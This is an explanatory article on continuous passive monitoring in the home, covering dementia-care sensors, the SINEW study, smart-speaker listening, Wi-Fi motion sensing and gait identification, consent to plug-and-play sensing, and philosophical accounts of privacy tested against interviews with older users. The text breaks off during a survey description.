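# Continuous passive monitoring by AI in the home: privacy, consent and the sense of being watched

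## What continuous passive monitoring at home is

Continuous passive monitoring is sensing that runs all the time and needs no action from the person sensed. At home, motion detectors, door switches, bed mats, microphones, cameras or wristbands take readings, and software uses the readings to infer that a resident slept badly, went out less this month, missed a dose of medicine or may have memory problems. Much of the research concerns the care of older people, especially those with dementia, but the sensors are also used outside such care. Amazon (2026) now sells a loudspeaker with a built-in camera for about $250, and one for about $100 with a hub that connects to lights, locks and thermostats.

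*Diagnostic digital phenotyping in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*, a systematic review of phones and sensors in psychiatry, defines a method as active if the person has to respond to prompts, perform tasks or report symptoms, and as passive if data collection needs none of this. Devices vary in how passive they are. A motion detector on the wall needs nothing from anyone, while a wristband works only if somebody charges it and puts it on. Several of the 48 studies reviewed in *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) reported adherence to wearables of only 50 to 70% among people with dementia.

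### Buttons, questionnaires and recordings

An emergency button, usually on a pendant or wrist strap, sends a call for help when the wearer presses it. She must recognise the emergency, remember the button and be able to reach it. *AI Caretaker* (Dhingra and Nichols, 2026) argues that confusion or panic can prevent a person with dementia from doing these things, and proposes a microphone that is always on instead. But the button's reliance on the wearer also protects her privacy, because it reveals almost nothing about her until she chooses to press it.

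A questionnaire or memory test needs the person to take part, and it captures one moment. Párraga Vico, Morcillo Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Based Technologies for the Detection of Unwanted Loneliness in Older Adults*, describe questionnaires as "snapshots" affected by memory and current mood, and add that stigma may lead older people to understate how lonely they are. Sensors can collect data between questionnaires, but they don't measure loneliness directly. A door contact can show how many hours a widow spends out of the house, which is relevant to social isolation. Loneliness is her sense that she has less company than she wants, and the reviewers note that the two correlate only modestly. She can also decline to answer a question about loneliness, whereas a door contact records her comings and goings without giving her a chance to decline each time.

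When a camera only records or transmits pictures, a person has to look at them before any conclusion can be drawn. Once software recognises a person, a posture or a routine in the pictures, the camera is part of a monitoring system, even if it keeps no pictures. One device can both transmit pictures and monitor. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, a relative can look into a room through the camera of some Echo devices (Amazon's speakers and smart displays). The device also processes camera data and reports events to Amazon's servers, such as a person being nearby or facing the screen. Monitoring is also possible with depth cameras, which measure distances and produce no ordinary image. Kadem and colleagues cite a two-week study in seven single-resident apartments, where low-resolution depth cameras were enough to recognise standing, sitting and watching television.

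### What the sensors register and what people use them for

Engineers divide the sensors into wearable sensors, which touch the body, and ambient sensors, which sit in the room. The table is based on the dementia-care studies that Kadem and colleagues reviewed, but most of these sensors are also used in consumer products.

| Sensor | What it registers | What software infers from it |
|---|---|---|
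| Infrared motion sensor | Movement in front of it, but not whose | Which room is in use, activity levels, getting up at night |
| Door contact | The opening and closing of a door, cupboard or box | Outings, time at home, missed medicine |
| Bed sensor | Pressure on the mattress; some models also pick up heartbeat and breathing | Length of sleep, interruptions, leaving the bed |
| Radar | Radio reflections from a body, in the dark and through clothing | Falls, walking pattern, breathing, presence in bed |
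| Microphone | Speech, but also coughs, alarms and footsteps | Requests, agitation, walking pattern |
| Camera | Images, or in some models only distances | Posture, activity, risk of falling, sometimes pulse from slight changes in skin colour |
| Wearable | Acceleration and pulse; some models measure how well the skin conducts electricity | Steps, sleep, stress |

A sensor's name may not suggest everything listed in the right-hand column. For example, a microphone can yield information about health even when nobody is speaking. In a study of ten older adults, researchers used only the sound of footsteps to measure how the participants walked.

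In dementia care, monitoring is used for falls, sleep, cognition and behaviour. Bed mats and radar signal that someone has got up at night. Pressure-sensitive floors and body-worn motion sensors pick up an unsteady gait. Electrodes in a sock measure skin conductance, which may give early warning of agitation. For cognition, software checks for changes in a person's routine. One system followed a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease for 490 days, tracking her sleep, outings, washing and cooking. Most of the patterns it found matched what a nurse learned from regular interviews, and some were changes the nurse had not yet noticed.

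A single case proves little about other people, and small studies are typical of the field. Most validated systems in the review involved fewer than 20 participants, and most trials lasted weeks or months and took place in rich countries with mainly white participants. More sensing also does not by itself keep people independent. The review cites a study by Gathercole and colleagues in which assistive technology kept people living independently no longer than a basic pendant alarm did.

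### From signal to recipient: the SINEW study

A door sensor registers only that a door has opened; that someone has gone out, or that their health is declining, has to be inferred. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation*, a scoping review, describes the steps: a sensor captures data, software converts the data into features, and further analysis, often by machine learning, uses the features to identify a clinical state. Home monitoring often adds an alert sent to a recipient.

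Singapore's SINEW study (Sensors in-Home for Elder Wellbeing) is a complete example of this kind of monitoring. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* (Moon, Abdul Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The team aims to recruit 200 people aged 65 or over who live independently and have either normal cognition or mild cognitive impairment, a decline too slight to affect daily life much. It hopes to distinguish normal ageing from mild impairment, early dementia, frailty and the reversible stage before frailty, and to predict who will move from one state to another.

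A participant who lives alone gets three infrared motion sensors (living room, bedroom and kitchen), contact sensors on the front door and a medicine box, a sensor under the mattress, a wristband that records steps and heart rate, and radio tags for keys and wallet. None of the home sensors records sound or video. A small computer in the living room, called the gateway, collects the readings and sends them to a server over the mobile network.

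For the medicine box, the signal is a reading each time the lid opens. Software counts the readings in each five-minute interval of the day, then records one lapse if the box stays shut throughout the hours when a dose is due. The feature is the number of lapses, averaged over a week or a month.

If the medicine box stays shut, the simplest inference is that the participant forgot her medicine. This can be wrong because, according to the protocol, many older people move their pills into weekly organisers. A much more ambitious inference is that she is on the way to cognitive impairment. For that, the team plans to train machine-learning models on features from all the sensors, together with clinical data, and to check the results against a yearly clinical diagnosis.

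SINEW uses a much simpler rule for its alert. If a participant who lives alone appears to be at home but the sensors detect no expected movement for 24 hours, the system notifies the research team. A failed gateway, a holiday or a collapse could each explain the lack of movement, so staff first check travel plans and earlier readings. If the checks don't account for it, they contact the participant, then her carers or next of kin, and then community partners. The family may not hear about the alert if the participant answers the phone.

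Motion and door sensors cannot tell one person from another, so homes with several occupants need a different kit. In these homes, the team replaces the motion sensors with three Bluetooth receivers that locate a wristband or tag. This lets the system identify the participant, but makes it somewhat less passive because she must carry the wristband or tag at all times.

By June 2025 the study had enrolled 138 people. Recruitment continues until March 2030 and full analysis has not begun, so SINEW has a detailed design but no evidence yet that its sensors can predict dementia or frailty. The number of readings will be a poor measure of how strong the results are, because what the models can learn about decline depends on how many people decline. Two hundred people over three years would produce 219,000 daily records, but the team expects only about 60 of those people to develop impairment or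 dementia in that time.

### How a smart speaker listens

The most familiar home sensor is probably the microphone in a smart speaker, and accounts differ on whether it is "always listening". McClure (2026), in *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening*, says that it technically is, though it does not record all the time. Umar Iqbal, an expert quoted by WashU, says that it is not. Amazon (2018) also denied it, in a letter to two US senators that explains the mechanism. The dispute is mostly over the word "listening", because the mechanism is not in doubt.

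While the microphones are on, sound from the room enters a short buffer in the speaker's temporary memory, where new sound continuously overwrites old. A program on the device compares the sound's acoustic pattern with that of the wake word, such as "Alexa". Amazon says that if there is no match, the device doesn't store the sound or send it anywhere. If it matches, a light comes on and the device starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word. Software on the servers checks for the wake word again and ends the stream if it finds none. Otherwise it converts the speech to text, carries out the request and closes the stream when the person seems to have finished talking. Amazon's current privacy page, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, gives much the same account and adds that a button on the device cuts the power to the microphones.

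Errors occur at the first step, when the device listens for its wake word. In its letter, Amazon explained how one couple's speaker mistook their conversation for a request to send a message. The software misheard a word as the wake word and treated the talk that followed as the request. The device asked aloud who should receive the message, and the software then interpreted background talk as a name in the couple's contacts and as the word "right". Amazon knew of fewer than ten such complaints.

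Two later changes affect what audio leaves the house. Reid (2025) reports in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon* that all recordings have gone to Amazon's servers for processing since 28 March 2025. The device still starts recording only after something has activated it, so the title overstates the change. The second change loosens that condition through Follow Up Mode, a setting in Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant, that lets customers continue without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that the software may then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request.

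A speaker that responds only to its wake word barely counts as continuous passive monitoring. It senses constantly but infers only whether someone has said that word, which is a deliberate act, much like pressing a button. Other functions of the same speaker fit the definition better. Users can set some models to detect snoring or coughing at chosen hours. Some can also detect that a person is near, using ultrasound and in some cases Wi-Fi signals. Amazon says that no audio leaves the device for either purpose, but presence detection still sends its servers the conclusion that someone is there. Relatives with permission to "drop in", or open a call that nobody has to answer, can also see whether someone has recently been near the device.

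The prototype that Dhingra and Nichols built for people with mild dementia has no wake word. It transcribes any speech above a set loudness and sends the text to a server, where GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, processes it with the last five minutes of conversation. The model returns a spoken reply and assesses whether the words indicate an emergency, an activity or taking medicine. In an emergency, the carer gets a text message with a severity score from 0 to 100. The carer can read the rest on a web page. The developers gave the model no definition of an emergency and no rule for scoring one. The paper describes transcription as happening on the device, but the speech recogniser it names is an online Google service, so the audio leaves the home as well. The developers tested the prototype on 12 scripted scenarios, not on patients.

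### Who is who in a monitored home

The monitored person is the one the system is meant to draw conclusions about. The account holder, who may be someone else, controls the settings and the data. A bystander is anyone the sensors pick up who neither owns the device nor is its intended subject.

An invented household shows how these roles divide. Ruth is 79 and lives alone. She has a smart speaker, a router, and a watch that tracks her pulse and sleep. Her daughter Clare, who lives in another town, set up the devices and holds all the accounts. A paid carer comes on weekday mornings, and Clare's nine-year-old son stays at weekends.

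Ruth is the person monitored. Amazon ties voice recordings to the account, so Clare can play back what her mother asked the speaker. Ruth has no login and would have to ask Clare to hear them. The carer is a bystander and may worry that the devices also keep a record of her work, as care staff did in a study that Kadem and colleagues cite.

The grandson is a bystander too, and his movements can make the data about Ruth misleading. Suppose he goes to the kitchen for a glass of water at two on a Saturday morning. The speaker correctly detects that someone is there, but software designed for a single occupant would record that Ruth was up in the night, and Clare would ring to ask her mother why she is sleeping badly. The carer's visits could hide Ruth's inactivity by making the home look busy in a month when she hardly left her chair.

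The devices also record Clare when she visits. She can open the app afterwards, see what they recorded and delete much of it, so she is not a bystander.

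## Plug-and-play sensing on devices already in the home

Ruth has a router for internet access. If it is a recent model leased from Comcast, an American internet provider, Clare could also use it to detect movement in her mother's home, without anyone buying or fitting anything. She would open an app, tick a box and choose up to three devices already on the network, such as the smart speaker. Her phone could then alert her when somebody walked between the router and the speaker.

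Plug-and-play sensing is monitoring that starts with little or no installation, often on a device the household acquired for another purpose. It comes in three forms: a kit the family installs, a feature a company adds to an existing device through an update, and a product that combines several sensors.

Texas A&M University's *A smarter home could ease the strain of dementia care* describes a kit that researchers are developing for relatives of people with dementia to install themselves, though this still takes some work. A single phone app will combine readings from radar, door and window contacts, smoke alarms, electricity meters, smartwatches and cameras. It will alert the carer if, for example, the front door opens at 3 a.m. or the stove stays on longer than usual. The team uses Home Assistant, an open-source platform for controlling smart devices, partly to keep the kit affordable,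 and wants families to be able to adapt it to their own needs.

A software update can add motion sensing to hardware already in the home. Comcast's motion sensing comes with a new version of the customer's app, and TechSpot notes that there is no new device to buy, install or charge. Other companies offered Wi-Fi sensing earlier. Linksys introduced it in 2021 and later dropped it, and Wiz added it to its smart light bulbs in 2023.

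A combined product, such as one of Amazon's latest speakers or displays, has the sensors inside something that people buy for music, video calls or the weather forecast. The buyer plugs in a new device and probably knows that it has a microphone, but she may not know that it can also emit ultrasound.

### How Wi-Fi sensing works

Wi-Fi sensing means inferring what is happening in a space from changes in the radio signals that cross it. Waves from a router reach a thermostat both directly and by bouncing off walls and furniture. A human body reflects, absorbs and scatters the waves, so the combined signal the thermostat receives changes when somebody moves.

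Wi-Fi equipment measures this mixture anyway, because it has to correct errors in transmission. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) explain in *BFId* that each transmission begins with a pattern the receiver already knows. The receiver compares this pattern with the one that arrived and uses the difference to repair the rest of the message. The difference also contains information about whatever lay in the signal's path.

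The crudest measure is the overall strength of the signal, which is enough to detect a person but too unstable for finer work. Wi-Fi divides its signal among many narrow frequencies, and a more detailed measure, channel state information (CSI), records how much each one weakened and how far its wave shifted. Engineers write CSI as an array *H* of *N* × *M* × *K* complex numbers, for *N* receiving antennas, *M* transmitting antennas and *K* frequencies. The size of each number gives the strength, and its angle gives the shift. In one experiment by Todt and colleagues, two antennas and 53 frequencies gave 106 complex numbers, or 212 values, at every reading.

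In an empty room, *H* stays much the same from one reading to the next. When someone crosses the room, it fluctuates. A basic motion detector only has to measure the fluctuation and send an alert when it passes a threshold. Recognising a particular person or activity is much harder, and usually requires a machine-learning model trained on recordings labelled with who was walking or what they were doing.

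Sensing is becoming a normal part of Wi-Fi equipment. According to The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors*, a standard for Wi-Fi sensing, 802.11bf, was ratified in 2025, and chipmakers including Qualcomm and MediaTek are building it into newer chips. People who replace an old router may therefore get one that can sense movement, even if they weren't looking for that feature. Todt and colleagues criticised the plans for the standard because they contained no privacy protections.

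### Comcast's WiFi Motion

On 18 August 2026, Comcast launched Xfinity Shield, a bundle of network security, parental controls and home monitoring whose free features include WiFi Motion. Comcast (2026) advertises the bundle as protection for "tens of millions of homes and devices", and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Comcast rolls out new AI home-security system for internet users* (2026) reports that the company has 28 million home internet subscribers. Neither figure is the number of homes using WiFi Motion. Customers need a recent gateway (Comcast's name for its router) and have to turn the feature on, so The Next Web's headline is true only of what the routers can do. Rogers, which offers the feature in Canada, also leaves it off by default.

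In 2025, when only some customers had access to WiFi Motion, Comcast listed the setup steps on a support page. The customer finds the feature in the app, accepts the service agreement and privacy policy, and chooses up to three connected devices. Devices that stay in one place and are always on work best.

Each device and the gateway form a sensing area between them, which Comcast tells customers to picture as an oval. Movement inside the oval disturbs the signal. If the disturbance is large enough, the app records an event and can send a notification that names the device that sensed it but not the exact location. Continuous movement produces only one notification, and the app waits two minutes after the movement stops before sending another. The account holder can see the past seven days of events. In Home mode, notifications are off by default, but events still appear in the app.

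The settings suggest how crude the detection is. At high sensitivity a wave of the hand may trigger it, while at low sensitivity it takes something like a person dancing. An option to ignore small pets filters out movement by bodies under about 40 pounds (18 kg), and Comcast warns that the system cannot always tell a pet from a small child. Comcast also suggests lower sensitivity for people who share walls with neighbours, which implies that the router can detect bystanders moving in their own homes next door.

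Comcast says that WiFi Motion records no video, captures no images and does not identify individuals. Kohposh Kuda, a senior vice-president, told The Verge that it gives the average household "an adequate level of security protection". But under the service's terms, it is not a home security service, Comcast does not guarantee its performance, and customers are responsible for testing it periodically. The terms are the better guide for a family that wants to know whether an elderly parent is up and about.

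In the same terms, Comcast says that it does not monitor the motion or the notifications. But it reserves the right, subject to applicable law, to pass information from WiFi Motion to third parties "without further notice to you" in connection with a law-enforcement investigation or proceeding, a dispute to which Comcast is a party, or a court order or subpoena (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors*). The Register, a technology news site, pointed out that Comcast does not specify what information this covers. Legal limits on police access still apply. The provision about disputes is more surprising, because it could allow Comcast, in a dispute with a customer, to disclose when people moved about that customer's home.

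### Several sensors in one speaker

WiFi Motion relies on a single kind of signal, while Amazon's newest Echo devices combine several through a platform called Omnisense. Amazon lists the platform's inputs as audio, ultrasound, Wi-Fi radar, Wi-Fi CSI, an accelerometer (which measures movement of the device itself) and the camera on Echo Show displays. Not every device has all of these. The Echo Dot Max speaker, for example, has no camera. Amazon's examples of what the platform allows include a morning routine that starts when Alexa recognises a specific person, and a warning that the garage door is unlocked after 10 p.m.

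Combined sensors can fill one another's gaps. Ultrasound may show that somebody is in the kitchen, and a camera may show who it is. In Ruth's home, that could stop the software from recording a bad night for her when it was her grandson who got up for a glass of water. It would also identify him, which a simple motion detector would not.

Some Echo devices detect presence with ultrasound, which people cannot hear. According to Amazon's *What Is Presence Detection?*, certain models can pick up movements as slight as those of a person sitting still and reading. The ultrasound runs only while a feature that needs it is on, but Amazon writes that such a feature may be on "by default or your action". A customer might turn one on by creating an Occupancy Routine that switches off the lights in an empty room. The page does not list the features that are on by default, so an owner cannot tell from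 it whether presence detection is running on her own speaker.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is planning a home device that may combine more kinds of information. The company has confirmed little about it, and most of what is known comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in 2025 that the company would build an AI device with the designer Jony Ive (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*). In January 2026 another executive said that OpenAI would unveil it in the second half of the year. The details come from a Bloomberg report in July. According to Horne's (2026) summary in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, the device is a portable speaker with a camera and other sensors but no screen. It would use personal information such as emails to learn about its owner, and would increasingly act without being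 asked.

Android Authority's *OpenAI smart speaker could dial up the creepiness with a camera* (2026) reported in February that the speaker's camera would be used partly for facial recognition. In August, Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* relayed a price above $300 and a possible launch in 2027. Apple has sued OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets and is seeking an injunction that could delay the launch. If the reports are right, the device could draw inferences about its owner from both her correspondence and her movements around the kitchen. How much of this she gets to choose will depend partly on which functions are on by default.

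### Recognising people from Wi-Fi: the Karlsruhe experiment

When Comcast's WiFi Motion launched, Gizmodo mentioned it alongside German research, *BFId* from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, in which Wi-Fi data and AI identified people with 99.5% accuracy. WiFi Motion does not identify people.

A modern router can steer its signal towards each device, but it needs regular reports from the device on how the signal is arriving. Devices send these reports, called beamforming feedback, in compressed form and without encryption, so equipment within range can read them without joining the network. The Karlsruhe team studied whether the reports contain enough information to recognise people by the way they walk.

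In November 2024 the team recorded 197 people, with an average age of 23, walking along a set path. They measured the signals from four positions, one of them in the neighbouring room. They asked participants not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels, so that nothing would obstruct their gait. Each person walked the path about 40 times at a normal pace, and fewer times in a hurry, through a turnstile, with a backpack or carrying a crate. Because of technical faults, the team got usable feedback for only 161 of them. They trained a neural network on 80% of the normal walks, labelled by walker, and then had it identify the walker in the rest. It was right 99.5% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for guessing.

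The network still recognised people reliably when they carried things or walked fast. Results this good could mean that it had learned something else about each session, such as a change in the room, so the researchers tested it on recordings of the empty room from just before each participant came in. Even with two guesses, it matched only 2.3% of these recordings to the person who had been there just before or came in just after, which suggests that it was responding to the people walking.

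It did much worse when the position changed. A network trained on the position that had given the best results was less than 5% accurate on recordings from any of the others. Even between the two most similar positions, accuracy was only a little over 25%. The network could choose only among the 161 people it had trained on, so the study does not show how it would classify a stranger. Each person's training and test walks were recorded in a single visit of at most an hour, so it is unclear whether the network would recognise the same people a month later in different shoes.

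Comcast says WiFi Motion detects movement but does not try to identify who moved. To identify people as the Karlsruhe system did, it would need labelled recordings of the people in each home. Identification might be easier in a home than in the laboratory in some ways, because the same few residents walk down the same hallway every day, past devices that stay put. Loose clothing, pets and several people moving at once would make it harder. *BFId* did not test any of these conditions, so its 99.5% accuracy is weak evidence of how well identification would work in a family home.

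Laboratory systems that use ordinary hardware are nevertheless improving. In *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used consumer Wi-Fi devices with rearranged antennas. Their system recognised what people were doing with 90% accuracy and located their joints with an average error of under 9 centimetres. They report that it also works well in rooms and with people that were not in the training data. No ordinary router works this way. But if consumer radios can capture this much, what a router infers will depend increasingly on its software, which a company can change remotely. Kuda describes WiFi Motion as a foundation for "more advanced use cases", and Comcast has mentioned services to help people grow old at home.

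### Does owning the device mean agreeing to the sensing?

It is tempting to say that anyone who keeps a sensing device at home has accepted the sensing. The missing-decision argument is that this doesn't follow:

1. A person agrees to be sensed only if, at some moment, she decides about it.
2. Plug-and-play sensing can begin without any such moment.
3. Therefore a person can own the device without having agreed to the sensing.

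The first premise is plausible only if "decides" includes unspoken choices. A visitor who walks down the hall has arguably agreed to the motion sensor in the hall light if she knew about it and could have stayed out. But an owner who doesn't know that her speaker emits ultrasound has had no chance to accept or refuse it.

A company could object that customers made the decision earlier, when they accepted terms that allow for updates. But someone who leased a gateway before 2025 was choosing an internet connection and could hardly have considered a feature that Comcast had not yet launched. The objection is stronger for an Echo, because Amazon promotes its sensing openly and a buyer can read about it beforehand. Even so, Amazon describes the aim as "ambient AI experiences that fade into the background of daily life", and people are less likely to reconsider something they have stopped noticing.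 Whether ticking a box amounts to valid consent also depends on other conditions, such as whether people understand what they are agreeing to.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the product. A relative who installs a dementia-care kit has to decide where to put the radar, so she, at least, has made a decision. Amazon's default settings are the best evidence for the premise, because a feature that uses presence detection may be on before the owner has heard of it. Comcast's current version is poor evidence for it, at least for the account holder.

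A company or a daughter who wants to claim that a person agreed to the sensing needs more evidence than the router in that person's hall. This doesn't show that the sensing is harmful, or that owners would refuse if asked.

Comcast's WiFi Motion is off until the customer turns it on, accepts the terms and selects the devices, so critics who write as if Comcast had turned on the sensing in every home are wrong. These steps restore the missing moment of choice for the person holding the phone, who has several chances to stop. In Ruth's case, however, that person is Clare. Ruth lives with the sensing and may never see the screen that offers it. Comcast's *Detect Movement in Your Home with WiFi Motion* suggests using the feature to check that children got home from school on time, which also means sensing people other than the one who chose to turn it on.

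The switch also protects people only as long as it stays off by default. Alex Blake of TechRadar, cited by The Next Web, worries that a future update could turn the feature on for everyone. This is speculation, and Comcast describes the feature as opt-in. But Comcast controls the default setting, and an update could also add new inferences without changing it. For example, a customer who agreed to motion alerts in 2026 could later have the steadiness of her walk assessed without her consent.

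Another reply is that cheap sensing reaches people whom installed systems do not. According to Texas A&M University, about 80% of Americans with dementia live in their own homes, 89% rely on relatives, friends or other informal carers, and about 20% live alone. Many of these households will never have sensors fitted by a research team or security firm. A free feature on a router, or a kit they can set up themselves, may be the only monitoring they get. Tyler Lacoma of CNET argues that presence sensing can also preserve privacy better than a camera, the obvious alternative.

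This benefit is mostly unproven so far. The Texas A&M project is at an early stage, with students wearing suits that mimic the effects of ageing and judo athletes simulating falls. The team plans to test the system in the homes of people with dementia only if the pilot succeeds and the team finds more money. Even a proven benefit would be a reason to offer the sensing, not evidence that anyone had agreed to it. Asking for consent first doesn't make the sensing expensive. Comcast's activation screens reach customers through the same app as the feature, and a daughter can ask for her mother's consent at no cost.

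Regulators could require professional installation so that somebody would have to ask for consent, but the cost would fall on the families who can least afford it, and some would go without monitoring.

Plug-and-play sensing is easier to remove from some devices than from others, though its supporters may describe it as easy to remove. Ruth can unplug the speaker, but she will lose her music and timers. If she unplugs the router, she loses the internet. Somebody has to change a setting in the app, which is on Clare's phone, to stop the motion sensing and keep the connection.

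## Privacy and what a sensed home gives away

Sensors in the home can reduce two kinds of privacy. Physical privacy means not being seen, heard or intruded on in one's own space. Ruth loses it if the carer walks in while she is washing, even if the carer learns nothing new about her. Informational privacy means limits on who holds, sees and uses information about a person. If an insurer buys a record of Ruth's sleep, she loses informational privacy, although nobody has come near the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* separates informational privacy from decisional privacy, the freedom to make intimate choices, such as whether to use contraceptives, without interference. Decisional privacy is close to what most people call autonomy.

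Ruth would lose both physical and informational privacy if she had a live camera in her bedroom. A motion detector in the hall barely affects her physical privacy, because nobody sees or hears her. But Clare can learn from its log how often Ruth gets up at night, and so can the company that stores the log and perhaps others. When a company emphasizes that its system has no camera, it is therefore reassuring people mainly about physical privacy.

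### Access, control and appropriate flow

Philosophers don't agree on what privacy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists accounts based on dignity, intimacy and personal relationships, among others. The three accounts that matter most for sensors in the home are limited access, control over information, and contextual integrity.

Ruth has privacy on the access account as long as other people do not actually get at her information or her private space, and on the control account as long as she decides who can get at them. The philosopher Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, separates the two with the example of a diary. Its owner leaves it in a café and returns half an hour later to find that a stranger has it but has not opened it. The owner had lost control of the diary, but Macnish argues that he lost no privacy,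 because nobody read it.

Julie Inness, whom Macnish regards as the most thorough defender of the control account, objects that the access account treats real violations as mere threats. In one of her examples, a woman hides under her bed from a peeping Tom at the bedroom window. He never sees her, yet he still seems to have invaded her privacy. Macnish replies that he did, by looking into a private room, even though he learned nothing about her. His reply is convincing, but it means the access account has to cover spaces as well as information.

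Macnish thinks that losing control can be harmful even when no privacy is lost. If the stranger hasn't read the diary but pretends that she has, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet, the owner is worse off than if she had read it and said nothing. Losing control also creates a risk, because whoever holds the information decides what happens to it, and may profit from a disclosure that harms somebody else. The company behind Ruth's watch, for example, can decide to keep and use ten years of her sleep records, even though a leak would harm her.

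The access and control accounts differ on whether Ruth loses privacy on nights when Clare doesn't open the app. On the control account, Ruth has already lost it, because Clare decides who sees the log. On the access account, Ruth loses it only when somebody looks. But it also matters whether the person looking has a legitimate reason to, and access alone doesn't distinguish a doctor from a nosy neighbour who reads the same sleep record.

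Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information (*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, 2019). A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as health care, education or family life. Patients describe their symptoms to doctors, and tenants show their finances to landlords, without losing privacy. A friend who repeats the details of someone's troubled marriage breaks a norm and so violates privacy, even if he learned them honestly.

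Nissenbaum gives existing privacy norms the benefit of the doubt but says they can be wrong. She judges a new flow of information by how it affects people's interests, whether it fits ethical and political values, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. For instance, she accepts that doctors may sometimes pass information to public health officials against a patient's wishes, because preventing contagion is one of the purposes of health care.

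### Night-time movement, sent to a daughter and to an insurer

Nissenbaum describes every flow of information by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information is passed on, such as consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion or sale. If a description leaves out any of the five, people may read it differently and disagree without noticing why.

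Suppose Ruth gets up at two and again at four in the morning. A sensor records this, Clare sees it in the app, and the monitoring company later sells the log to an insurer.

| Parameter | Flow to Clare | Flow to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ruth | Ruth |
| Sender | Ruth, through the monitoring service | The company that runs the service |
| Recipient | Clare, as her daughter | A health insurer, as the firm that sets her premium |
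| Type of information | Movement at night | Movement at night |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, so that Clare can check that she is all right | By sale, under terms that Clare accepted |

The flows have the same subject and type of information, so asking only how sensitive the data are would not distinguish them. Ruth is only loosely a sender, since all she does is walk down the hall, but it would be odd to call the device the sender. Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, treat a smart speaker as a medium, like a telephone, with people and organisations at either end.

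The flow of information to Clare is close to an existing norm, because daughters commonly ask their mothers how they slept. But a mother who is asked can answer "fine" and leave out the bad night, which she can't do when her daughter sees a log with times in it.

Selling Ruth's information to the insurer breaks the confidence in which the company received it. The insurer could argue that sound sleepers would pay less, and those sleepers' interests do count. But Ruth might pay more without having had any say, and the sale would undermine the purpose of the monitoring. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or avoid them. Similarly, if Ruth learned that her sleep data could raise her premium, she would have a good reason to leave her watch in a drawer.

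Contextual integrity is less helpful where no settled norm exists, and hardly any exist for a sensor that logs an old woman's trips down the hall. Nissenbaum acknowledges that many new data practices have no obvious predecessor, and recommends judging them directly by interests, values and purposes. She also concedes that an old norm may favour the powerful. People can use the framework's five parameters to see what has changed and still disagree about whether the change is acceptable.

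### Which flows older speaker users find appropriate

Cuadra and colleagues used the five parameters to interview older people about smart speakers. They placed Echo Show displays in the homes of five New Yorkers aged 62 to 85, four women and one man, who all lived alone and had been recruited through senior centres. After at least five weeks of use, they interviewed each participant by phone or video for between 52 minutes and just over two hours. The interviewer combined cards naming a recipient, a type of data and sometimes a condition, and the participant judged whether that flow of data was appropriate. The researchers tailored the cards to each person, for example by naming an exercise app the participant had used.

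The table gives the number of participants who found each flow appropriate, including those who hesitated or set conditions. Only three people judged the flows to outside app companies.

| Type of data | Amazon employee or contractor | Outside app company | Own doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a health questionnaire from the doctor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Questions asked of Alexa | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
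| List of interests, based on use of Alexa | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Times at which the person used Alexa | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |

Participants' willingness to share data depended on who would receive it, so a single ranking from harmless to sensitive can't explain their choices. Everyone would send the health answers to the doctor and nobody would send them to Amazon, while four people would let Amazon have a list of their interests and none would give it to the doctor. One woman explained that she might be on a dating site and wouldn't want her doctor to know. How the data might be used also mattered. One participant at first objected to the exercise company knowing when she exercised, but changed her mind when she considered that this might help it create more exercises.

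These answers fit contextual integrity well, but Cuadra and colleagues had built the cards from that theory, which gave participants little chance to think about privacy in another way. The questions were also about "you", so the answers record personal preferences, which may differ from a society's norms. Five people are too few to show how common any of these views is.

The interviews are stronger evidence of misunderstanding. None of the five people interviewed connected "an Amazon employee" with the people who develop and monitor Alexa. They thought of warehouse workers, delivery drivers or shop staff, and the interviewer had to explain that the employee could be a computer scientist. One woman trusted her speaker more than she trusted many people because it did not judge her, and she didn't want to appear "crazy" for the questions she had asked it. But anyone with the account password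 could have played her questions back.

The woman who mentioned the dating site had begun by saying that she didn't care who found out what she said or did. Murad, Munteanu and colleagues found a similar attitude when they interviewed 12 people aged 70 to 90 for *The Privacy of Voice-Enabled Smart Home Technologies for Older Adults*. The participants generally felt that their data "was not important to anyone", except for financial information. A broad question about privacy may therefore miss objections to particular flows of data. A long interview about privacy may also prompt some objections that people would not otherwise have had.

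### Perceived risk as data travel further from home

In a larger study, *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 412 adults in China online and interviewed 40 of them. All were users or potential users of home voice assistants. Most were fairly young, with 243 aged 26 to 35, and 328 held a bachelor's degree. Each participant considered 35 to 40 combinations of a function and a type of data, such as location used for calling a taxi, and rated the privacy risk of each from 1 to 7 according to how far the data travelled and who received them.

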